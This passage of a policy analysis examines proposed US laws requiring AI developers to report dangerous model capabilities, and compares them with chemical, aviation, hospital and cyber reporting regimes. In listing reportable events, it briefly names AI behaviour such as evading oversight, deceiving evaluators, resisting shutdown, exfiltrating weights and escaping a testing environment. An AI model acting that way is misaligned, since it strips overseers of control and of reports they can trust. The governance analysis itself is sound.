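| Companies with publicly traded shares in the US | Investors, by public filing | Material cybersecurity incidents | Within four business days of finding them material | No |

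## The case for a legal duty to report dangerous capabilities

None of the incident-reporting duties now in force covers the virus finding. On 25 June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make certain dangerous capabilities reportable in themselves. Developers of designated models would have seven days to report such a capability to the Secretary of Commerce.

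### Why supporters want a duty

Supporters argue that a government can't prepare for a danger it doesn't know about. Officials who have never seen the virus result have no reason to ask DNA suppliers to screen orders more closely. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, quotes AI Policy Network president Mark Beall, who says the government needs "a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says leaders need to spot and respond to risks before they grow. Beall adds that the bill would not dictate how companies innovate. It gives the Commerce Department no power to block a release.

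Another argument for the duty is that voluntary reporting puts candid companies at a competitive disadvantage. A developer that volunteers the virus result takes on the burdens of reporting, while a rival with an equally dangerous model can stay silent and still benefit from whatever precautions the government takes. If every developer had to report, a report would no longer mark one company out as unusually dangerous. The duty would also spread the risk of lawsuits across the industry, though it would not remove it.

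Moran believes a separate bill on reporting rules could attract support from both parties and move faster than a larger AI bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

### What Moran's bill would make reportable

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue regulations identifying which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill sets no computing threshold of its own. The regulations could use capability thresholds or other kinds, and the Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable. The duty would also cover a company that modifies an existing model enough for it to cross a threshold.

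A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these had occurred:

1. Behaviour in which a model attempts to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
2. Theft of model weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to move its weights without permission.
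3. Capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure, to a degree that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
4. Evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.
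5. Capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by giving uplift to those who would otherwise lack the ability, again to a degree that could pose serious risks.
6. Near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming one of the above.
7. Any other capability or incident related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation.

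The virus finding fits the weapons category well. The gap between the two groups of volunteers is uplift as the bill uses the term. The duty covers a capability that "could" help, so it would apply even if the developer had not grown a virus. The bill exempts some results of deliberate testing, but only if they concern attempts to evade oversight, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. The weapons category has no such exemption, so the developer would have to report the result even if it shelved the model.

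The bill's wording is awkward because it refers to "reportable activity" that "has occurred", and a capability is not an event. A developer could argue that nothing is reportable until somebody uses the model to do something. That argument would probably fail, since two of the categories begin with the word "capabilities" and the bill requires each report to describe the relevant "incident, behavior, or capability".

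Designation is a more serious problem. If the Secretary publishes a list of named models, it will leave out any model that officials have never heard of. Designating a class, such as every model above a certain threshold, would cover unreleased models in that class from the start. The bill's reference to thresholds suggests that the Secretary would designate classes, but the bill doesn't say so outright.

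The near-miss category covers the user from the earlier example, whose plan fails because a DNA supplier refuses the order. Serious harm must have been reasonably likely, and something other than the developer's safeguards must have prevented it. The bill's examples are a third party's conduct and a user's lack of skill or intent. If the developer's filter had blocked the user's request, this category would not require a report. Safety engineers could learn from blocked requests too, but widely used models may refuse so many that reporting each one would make other reports hard to find.

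### The clock, Congress and the penalties

The developer must report what it found, when it found it, what it knows about the cause, and what the finding may mean for national security or public safety. It can file before it has all the facts and add to the report later. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

For a report of that urgency, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber, including the Speaker, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The text applies this deadline only where the risk is imminent or ongoing, although Moran's office describes it as covering evidence that a model can improve itself. Another clause allows 30 days, but an imprecise cross-reference makes it unclear whether this applies to all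 other reports or only to supplementary ones.

The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The Secretary could subpoena records and testimony. Without that power, a regulator would have little chance of discovering a test that a company ran in private. The bill also limits the use of a report against the company that filed it.

In the earlier inequality, *F* was zero because a developer committed no offence by staying silent. Moran's bill would make silence an offence, while a timely report would still carry no penalty. On legal terms alone, reporting would then pay when

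*pF > C*,

where *p* is the chance that the government discovers the silence and *C* is the cost of reporting. Suppose a report would delay a release at a cost of $50 million, and the developer puts its chance of being caught at 10%. If the Secretary imposed the maximum for *d* days of silence, *F* would be $2 million × *d*, and reporting would pay once *d* exceeded 250. At a 50% chance of discovery, it would pay after 50 days. These figures are only illustrative, and the Secretary would have to consider mitigating factors before setting a penalty. They do show that a large fine has limited force if Commerce rarely learns of a concealed finding.

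### The FRONTIER Act and the draft behind it

Moran's bill followed a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its main requirements for frontier models included reports of critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and checks by independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The draft would also have suspended some state AI laws for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House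 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July. The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. She said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he saw flaws in it, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

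The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury requirement for unauthorised access to model weights and for loss of control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES judged to fall below California's threshold, would probably count as loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. The virus finding would still not count, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

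| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Can a capability alone trigger the developer's report? | Yes | No |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent |
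| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation, counted daily |
| Confidentiality of reports | Exempt from federal and state public-records laws | Only staff with a need to know; no express exemption from public-records law |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| State reporting laws | Left in place | Displaced |

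Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would learn about the virus capability, but the bill wouldn't give it the power to stop the release. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary suspend development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but wouldn't require the developer to report the capability that creates the risk.

The FRONTIER Act does give Commerce other ways to find out about dangerous capabilities. A developer must publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it deploys a model, and if it redacts anything, it must send officials the full version. Large developers must also summarise the risks of internal use every three months, much as they must in California. They could report any other catastrophic risk from their models through a confidential channel, but the bill wouldn't require them to.

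A licensed outside auditor could warn officials before release at the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor must report to officials at least every six months, and also within seven days of deciding that new information or "emergent model capabilities" have undermined its earlier finding that the company was managing its risks acceptably. If it decides that a model's poorly controlled risks have become an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The virus result might well lead an auditor to file one of these reports, but only if the auditor learned of it and concluded that the company's precautions were no longer good enough.

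Under Section 4, which contains the reporting duties, state attorneys general can sue developers that breach the section, and can sign up to receive the incident reports. The section doesn't protect developers from liability. The bill grants immunity only to the auditors, who could be sued over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

The preemption clause, which would override state law, is broader than the federal duty. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It defines incident reporting to include "other events" in development or testing that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, and risk transparency to include disclosures about a model's capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would therefore probably override a state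 law requiring developers to report findings like the virus result, even though the Act has no equivalent duty.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

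None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9477 and H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Moran will be in the minority, but he co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain with a Republican still in the White House.

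### The precedent in chemical law

Chemical companies have had a similar duty since 1976. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act applies to anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical commercially. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The only exception is if they know the EPA already has adequate information.

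An animal study can be enough to trigger this duty, even if the company has broken no rule and hurt no one. The EPA also applies the duty to chemicals still in research and development. Under its guidance, companies generally have 30 days to report and should not wait for conclusive proof. If AI models were subject to an equivalent rule, the developer would have to report the virus result, because the volunteers' scores reasonably support the conclusion that the model is dangerous, even though no one has tried the plans in a laboratory.

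Many chemical companies failed to report, and in 1991 the EPA opened a Compliance Audit Program for them. Participants searched their files for studies they should have submitted and paid a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others. The program capped each company's total at $1 million. The law otherwise allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day. The EPA received more than 10,000 submissions.

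That number overstates how much companies had concealed. Under the cap, a company reached its maximum penalty after 167 ordinary studies and could add any others for free, so it had good reason to submit doubtful ones as well. Even so, the programme shows that much information can go unreported for years despite a legal duty. It also shows how a duty can make leniency useful, since the EPA could offer chemical companies reduced penalties because failing to report was already an offence.

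DuPont, which used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, kept a finding about it from regulators for two decades. In 1981 the company obtained evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It later learned that the chemical had entered public drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. The EPA learned of this information in 2001 from a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont. The agency later alleged that DuPont had failed to report it as section 8(e) required.

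In December 2005 DuPont settled the case without admitting liability, agreeing to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. The cash penalty is about $1,400 for each day of the 20 years before the lawyer came forward.

The DuPont case is both a precedent for Moran's bill and a warning to its supporters. The duty to report gave the EPA grounds to act against a company that had not disclosed a danger, but the agency learned of the danger only through a private lawsuit. The bill's subpoena power would help only if officials knew where to look. Chemical regulators also have established ways to measure toxicity, while developers and governments still disagree on how to measure uplift.

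### Burden

The developer already knows what a capability report would describe, so most of the direct cost is writing it up and having lawyers review it. Moran's bill keeps that cost down by accepting incomplete first reports. It doesn't require new tests, although the Secretary's thresholds might lead companies to run some. For a developer large enough to train a frontier model, the paperwork alone seems a weak reason to reject the duty.

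A better objection is that a federal duty would duplicate state ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he warns that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Moran's bill would leave state laws in place, so a company might have to report a single loss of control separately to Commerce, California and New York, on three different timetables. Congress could let one form satisfy all three requirements, or displace the state duties, as the original FRONTIER Act would. Displacing them makes more sense if the federal duty covers at least as much as they do.

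The definitions could also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a separate federal framework, objects that regulators lack agreed ways to evaluate loss of control or even cyber and weapons capabilities. It points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Moran's bill avoids part of this problem by listing its categories in the statute. But nobody has to report anything until the Secretary designates some models, and the 180-day deadline could be missed.

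### Over-reporting

Because the penalty grows daily, a cautious company will report doubtful cases. The category for evading oversight is the most likely to produce too many reports, because it does not require the behaviour to be serious. An AI agent that gets round a minor permission setting while doing a customer's work might count. The Secretary would have to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, but could not use a regulation to delete a category that Congress had enacted.

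This criticism applies less to the weapons category, which requires uplift that could pose serious risks. Developers also run careful human trials like the virus test much less often than they see an agent misbehave. The cyber category falls in between. If most new frontier models can materially help hackers, Commerce will receive a report about nearly every one. Officials could still learn from repeated reports how widely a capability has spread, but the reports would no longer serve as warnings. Congress could reduce the number of minor reports by adding a seriousness test to the oversight category and asking for periodic summaries of less serious cases.

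### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its products, but they are stricter when a law requires it to express an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess in writing how their services might harm children, and to give those assessments to the state on request.

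A developer could raise a similar objection to Moran's bill. The volunteers' scores are facts, but whether a capability "could pose serious risks" is a judgement, and the report must also describe any known or reasonably suspected implications for national security. Keeping the report confidential may not overcome the objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities disclose their major donors to California, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. However, the Court based that decision on freedom of association, and a company's test results are much further from political activity than a donor list.

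The government would have a strong reply. Few public interests are weightier than preventing a biological attack, and requiring a confidential report to one department interferes with speech far less than requiring a public warning. Chemical companies have had to report substantial risks for decades, although that doesn't guarantee that judges would uphold a new duty for AI. Congress could make a challenge harder to win by requiring developers to report the test's methods and results, and leaving officials to decide what they mean for national security.

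## The case for barring the use of a report against its author

A developer that tells Commerce about the virus finding creates a dated record of what it knew. As Hoefer points out, a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Use protection bars anyone from using a report as evidence, or for enforcement, against the party that made it. Its supporters think reporting should not leave a party worse off than staying silent. The rule is narrower than immunity because the company remains liable for what it did. Victims can still sue it and prosecutors can still charge it, using the evidence they would have had if it had never reported.

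Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain why a government might agree not to use a report against its author. Reporting systems can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both. A voluntary system will not teach anyone much if the agency that receives the reports may fine companies for what they disclose.

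Use protection lowers *C*, the cost of reporting. In the earlier example of a $50 million delay and a 10% chance of discovery, reporting became cheaper than silence after 250 days. If the developer also sees a 1% chance of a lawsuit in which its report would add $500 million to the damages, that threshold rises to 275 days without use protection. The protection makes little difference with these invented figures, but it would matter far more to a developer that fears lawsuits more than delay.

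### What subsection (d) protects

Subsection (d) of Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from obtaining a report through discovery (the compulsory exchange of documents before trial), offering it in evidence or otherwise using it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the same rule covers any communication or material created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report, such as drafts and emails about the wording.

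A separate clause bars federal, state and local governments from using "information submitted" under the bill to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The clause covers the facts in the report as well as the document itself, so a regulator couldn't avoid it by copying those facts into a complaint.

The developer also keeps any legal privilege it had. Most federal appeals courts hold that once a company shows a confidential legal memo to the government, it can no longer withhold the memo from private plaintiffs. Under the bill, a developer could send Commerce its lawyers' analysis of the virus finding and still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

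The bill makes these exceptions:

1. The Secretary and other federal agencies may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
2. Officials may use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. If a developer reports three weeks late, Commerce can use the dates in the report to prove it.
3. The bill does not affect anyone's liability for the underlying incident, conduct or capability if a claimant or prosecutor can establish it from information obtained independently of the report.

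The protection has an odd scope. It applies only in cases against the developer that filed the report. If victims sued one of the developer's executives, or a company that had built a product on the model, subsection (d) would not stop them from demanding the report. In a case against the developer, the bar has no exception for the defence, so read literally, it would prevent the developer from showing a jury its own promptly filed report as proof that it had acted responsibly.

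False reports are another problem. The main federal immunity statute for witnesses lets prosecutors use protected testimony to prove perjury or a false statement. Moran's bill has no such clause. Commerce could fine a developer for a false report, since the fine would enforce the reporting duty, but a prosecutor who charged the company with lying to the government might be unable to use the report as evidence. Congress could fix this by adding a one-sentence exception for false statements.

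### A lawsuit after release

Suppose the developer reports the virus finding to Commerce, adds a filter to block questions about pathogens, and releases the model. A user gets past the filter and makes the virus, which kills many people. The victims' families sue for negligence, arguing that the developer knew how dangerous the model was and relied on a weak filter anyway.

| Document | Could the families obtain it? | Why |
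|---|---|---|
| The report to Commerce | No | The bill bars discovery of it |
| Drafts of the report and emails about its wording | No | The developer created them solely to prepare the report |
| The volunteers' plans, the graders' scores and the test logs | Probably | The developer created them to learn what the model could do |
| A memo advising executives whether to release the model | Probably, unless it is privileged legal advice | It served a business decision |
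| An analysis of the filter's weaknesses, later attached to the report | Probably | Engineers needed it to repair the filter |
| A report of the deaths to California under SB 53 | Possibly | Moran's bill covers only reports made under it, and SB 53 has no use protection |

The words "sole purpose" and the exception for independent information imply that test logs remain available, though the bill does not say so outright. The developer could argue that a log becomes part of the report once attached to it, but a court would probably protect only the attached copy. Otherwise, a company could keep any embarrassing file out of court by sending it to Commerce. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The families could therefore question the testers under oath about what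 they had found.

Tests that the developer runs after deciding to report are harder to classify. If the developer repeats the trial with more volunteers to give Commerce a firmer result, its lawyers could say that it did so solely for the report. The families would reply that the developer also used the result to decide whether to release the model. Voluntary federal practices published in October 2026 would strengthen that kind of reply for incidents during training and evaluation, because they call for documents that engineers would need even if nobody had to report anything. Hoefer says the practices include tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports, along with stronger controls before a system resumes operation.

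The families would lose the plainest admission in the case. A jury might find the developer's own account of the danger more persuasive than a spreadsheet of graders' scores. But if the developer had stayed silent, there would be no report, and the families would have had only the spreadsheet. In this case, subsection (d) does roughly what its supporters want.

### Regulating a developer and preventing a risk

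Suppose instead that Commerce officials read the report before the release and want the developer to wait until DNA suppliers have tightened their screening. The bill forbids them to use the report to "regulate" the developer but allows them to use it to "prevent" a risk to public safety, and an order to delay the release would do both.

The exception should prevail, because the bill provides that nothing in the restrictions may limit preventive use. But nearly every safety rule prevents some risk, so if a court read the exception broadly, the ban would cover little beyond regulation for other purposes, such as privacy or fair competition. If a court confined the exception to emergencies, officials writing ordinary safety rules would have to ignore what they had learned from reports. Under either reading, a developer would have little confidence about what will follow from its report.

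The bill would be clearer if it separated precautions against future harm from punishment for past conduct. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, for example, an emergency order suspending the model would be a precaution, while a fine for neglecting the danger until then would be the kind of enforcement action subsection (d) forbids.

The exception for preventing risks does not extend to state governments, because the bill borrows a definition of "agency" that covers only federal bodies. A state health department that somehow received the report could still warn hospitals, since a warning doesn't regulate the developer. But a state attorney general could not use the report to seek a court order against the release, even if an attack seemed imminent.

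The bill also leaves unclear whether material that Commerce obtains by inspection or subpoena counts as "submitted." If it doesn't, officials could obtain the test logs through an inspection and pass them to another regulator without the restrictions applying.

### Proving that evidence came from somewhere else

Courts already apply a similar rule to witnesses in criminal cases. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses refused to answer a grand jury's questions even though the government could not use their answers, or any evidence derived from them, to prosecute them. The Supreme Court held that the government could compel them to testify because they had this protection. If the government later prosecutes such a witness, it must prove that its evidence came from a legitimate source wholly independent of the testimony.

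The burden can be heavy. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under this kind of immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors had already sealed the evidence they had gathered, and a jury convicted him in 1989. A federal appeals court set the convictions aside the next year because trial witnesses had been exposed to his televised testimony and the judge had not examined closely enough whether it influenced theirs. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1991.

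Documents that existed before the protected disclosure can cause the same problem. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), a man with immunity had handed over 13,120 pages of records, which led prosecutors to charge him with tax and fraud offences. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that prosecutors could use the records because he had created them beforehand. Prosecutors had learned of the records through his compelled response, and couldn't show that they already knew the records existed or where they were.

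These decisions rest on the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which companies don't have, so courts would not have to apply them to Moran's bill. The bill leaves open who must prove that evidence is independent, and whether evidence found by following a lead in the report counts as independent. The ban on "otherwise" using a report suggests that it does not.

The answer would matter more to prosecutors than to the families. The families have never seen the report, and they would ask for the developer's safety tests in any lawsuit about these deaths. A federal prosecutor might have read it, because the bill allows Commerce to share reports with law enforcement agencies. Under a strict version of the *Kastigar* rule, that prosecutor would have to show that the case relied on knowledge of the virus test from another source. A bill that formally preserves criminal liability could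 therefore make some prosecutions impractical. Commerce could reduce this risk by recording who reads each report and keeping reports away from prosecutors who might later handle a case. Congress could also specify that records made in the ordinary course of testing always count as an independent source.

### Reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

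The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent service that opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report what went wrong, including their own errors. They can also report a danger before anything happens. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes "hazardous situations" as well as unsafe occurrences. Discovering a dangerous AI capability is closer to finding a hazardous situation than to having an accident.

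FAA regulations bar the agency from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement actions, except in cases involving accidents or criminal offences. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it can still record it, but will normally waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within 10 days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the person had no FAA violation in the previous five years. Reporting can therefore spare a pilot a penalty, whereas Moran's bill is meant only to ensure that a developer isn't worse off for reporting.

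By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight.

Moran's bill could copy the legal rule more easily than the anonymity. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, so a plaintiff who reads the published account can't tell whose mistake it describes. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful report about one of those models would often reveal which company wrote it.

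The bill also departs from the aviation model by having the Secretary of Commerce both receive reports and penalize late reporting. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary AI reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency that sets standards and doesn't enforce rules. The Secretary could have the institute receive the reports and another office handle penalties.

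Combining a duty to report with protection for the reporter is not unusual. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the European Union's aviation rules, which provide for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, require identifying details to be removed, and protect reporters from punishment. Those rules withhold protection for wilful misconduct or manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk. Subsection (d) has no such limit, so it would protect a developer's report even if the developer then released the virus-planning model without safeguards.

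### Reports from hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals and other healthcare providers send to patient safety organisations, which analyse errors and advise on preventing them. The reports and the analysis generally can't be used as evidence in civil, criminal or administrative cases, and plaintiffs can't obtain them through discovery.

The Act expressly excludes medical records, billing and discharge information, and other original records. It also excludes information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its patient safety system. A judge can release protected information for a criminal case after reviewing it privately, but only if it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Moran's bill would be stronger with both provisions. The exclusion for original records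 would make clear that the test logs are not protected, and the criminal exception would let a court release a report that contains the only proof of a serious offence.

Hospitals and patients have nevertheless gone to court over documents that serve more than one purpose. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law already required it to keep. AI developers could expect similar disputes wherever a state requires separate records of an event they have reported.

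The evidence on results is mixed. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% said the feedback had helped prevent future events, though this was their own assessment. The inspector general also studied patients' records, with less encouraging results: 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The decade covers most of the protected system's early years, but there was no comparison group, so the small difference doesn't show whether the Act reduced harm.

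A 2012 inspector general's report found that hospital staff had entered only about 14% of harmful events into their hospitals' internal reporting systems. Most of the other events went unreported because staff had not recognised them as reportable, a problem that legal protection does not address.

### Reports about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious server's address or a malware signature, with each other and the federal government. Sharing under the Act doesn't waive legal privilege, and public-records laws don't apply to what the government receives. The Act also shields companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself, which is more protection than a bar on using a report against the company that made it.

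Its rule on regulation is more precise than Moran's. Governments may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, but agencies with authority over cybersecurity may use it to inform general rules. A similar clause for AI would let officials use the virus report to write an industry-wide safety standard, but not to penalise the developer that filed it.

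The Act covers little of what a capability report would contain. A description of a flaw that a model found in a widely used program could qualify. A finding that the model is generally good at hacking probably wouldn't, and the virus finding has nothing to do with computer security. Companies must also remove personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing.

The cyber information-sharing law was still in force in early December 2026, but only through 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A defence bill the House has passed would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law had already lapsed briefly during the autumn 2025 government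 shutdown and again in early 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal over concerns about free speech.

Information that a company shares before a lapse stays protected, but the company can't count on protection for what it shares during one. Moran's bill has no expiry date, so its protection would be more useful to a developer that may be sued years after it reports.

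Legal protection has not guaranteed participation. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the Act was in force throughout. One cause was unrelated to liability: a federal agency stopped contributing because of security concerns. Companies can also share through other channels, so they may not have shared less overall.

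### What the number of reports can prove

The number of reports depends on both the number of dangerous events and the share of them that people report. If an industry has 100 such events and people report 20% of them, officials receive 20 reports. If the industry then halves the number of events and people report 80% of them, the number of reports doubles to 40.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects protected reports from charter and business aviation, faced this ambiguity in 2025 when the number of reports it received fell. It suggested seasonal effects, better compliance and safer flying as possible reasons, but cautioned that employees might have been reporting less. AIN (2025) considered reduced reporting more likely because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. The foundation's mid-year review, ACSF (2026), concludes that such data can show where risk is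 concentrated but not yet how much it has changed.

Reports may also be wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* cautions that the system does not verify or validate them. Even the programme's supporters can't count the crashes it has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". American airlines have become much safer since 1976, but they have also gained better aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment.

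Researchers can sometimes estimate how much goes unreported if they have another source of evidence. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. Commerce would have no comparable figure for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can find one without leaving evidence outside the company. With so few developers, a change from four reports a year to eight would mean very little. Officials would do better to judge the system by whether each report led to a precaution that nobody would otherwise have taken.

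### Evidence that victims might lose

The main objection to subsection (d) is that it could hide evidence from the people a model harms, including the developer's admission that it knew of the danger. A well-advised developer might also have its lawyers conduct as much of the investigation as possible for the stated purpose of preparing a report, which would leave less for victims' families to find in its ordinary files.

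Moran's press release, reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, mentions protection for sensitive information but does not discuss victims' access to evidence. But the bill's words "sole purpose" keep ordinary records outside the protection, and its third exception preserves liability that a claimant can prove independently. Victims would lose a document that the developer might never have written without the duty to report.

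That reply is persuasive only if the ordinary records survive, and the bill doesn't require developers to keep their test logs. Companies generally have to preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a developer whose model has not yet harmed anyone could delete old logs under a routine policy. If people died two years later, the report might be the only remaining record of what the company had known, and subsection (d) would keep it out of court. Congress could close this gap by making protection depend on keeping the underlying test records, and by letting a judge release the report if the developer had destroyed them.

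## The case for a safe harbour from liability

Even if subsection (d) of Moran's bill kept the report on the virus finding out of court, victims' families could still sue over the release of the model. On a stronger view, protecting the report is not enough because the developer mainly fears liability for the hazard itself, so the law should also offer a safe harbour. This rule would shield the developer from some of the liability or penalty for the hazard if it tested its model properly, reported any dangerous capability promptly and corrected the problem.

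Where no duty to report exists, silence costs nothing, so use protection can at best bring the cost of reporting, *C*, down to zero. A safe harbour can give the developer a positive reason to report. Let *q* be the chance that it will lose a lawsuit over the capability, *D* the damages, *s* the share of those damages that the safe harbour removes, and *M* the cost of meeting the other conditions. Reporting then pays when

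*qsD > C + M*.

Suppose the developer sees a 1% chance of losing a $10 billion case, and would have fixed the model anyway, so that *M* is zero. A safe harbour that removed 60% of the damages would be worth $60 million to it, more than the $50 million cost of delay in the earlier example. One that removed 40% would be worth only $40 million, so staying silent would still be cheaper. These figures are invented, but whatever the numbers, the protection is worth most to the developer that thinks a disaster most likely, which is the company officials would most want to hear from but least want to excuse.

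### The EPA's Audit Policy

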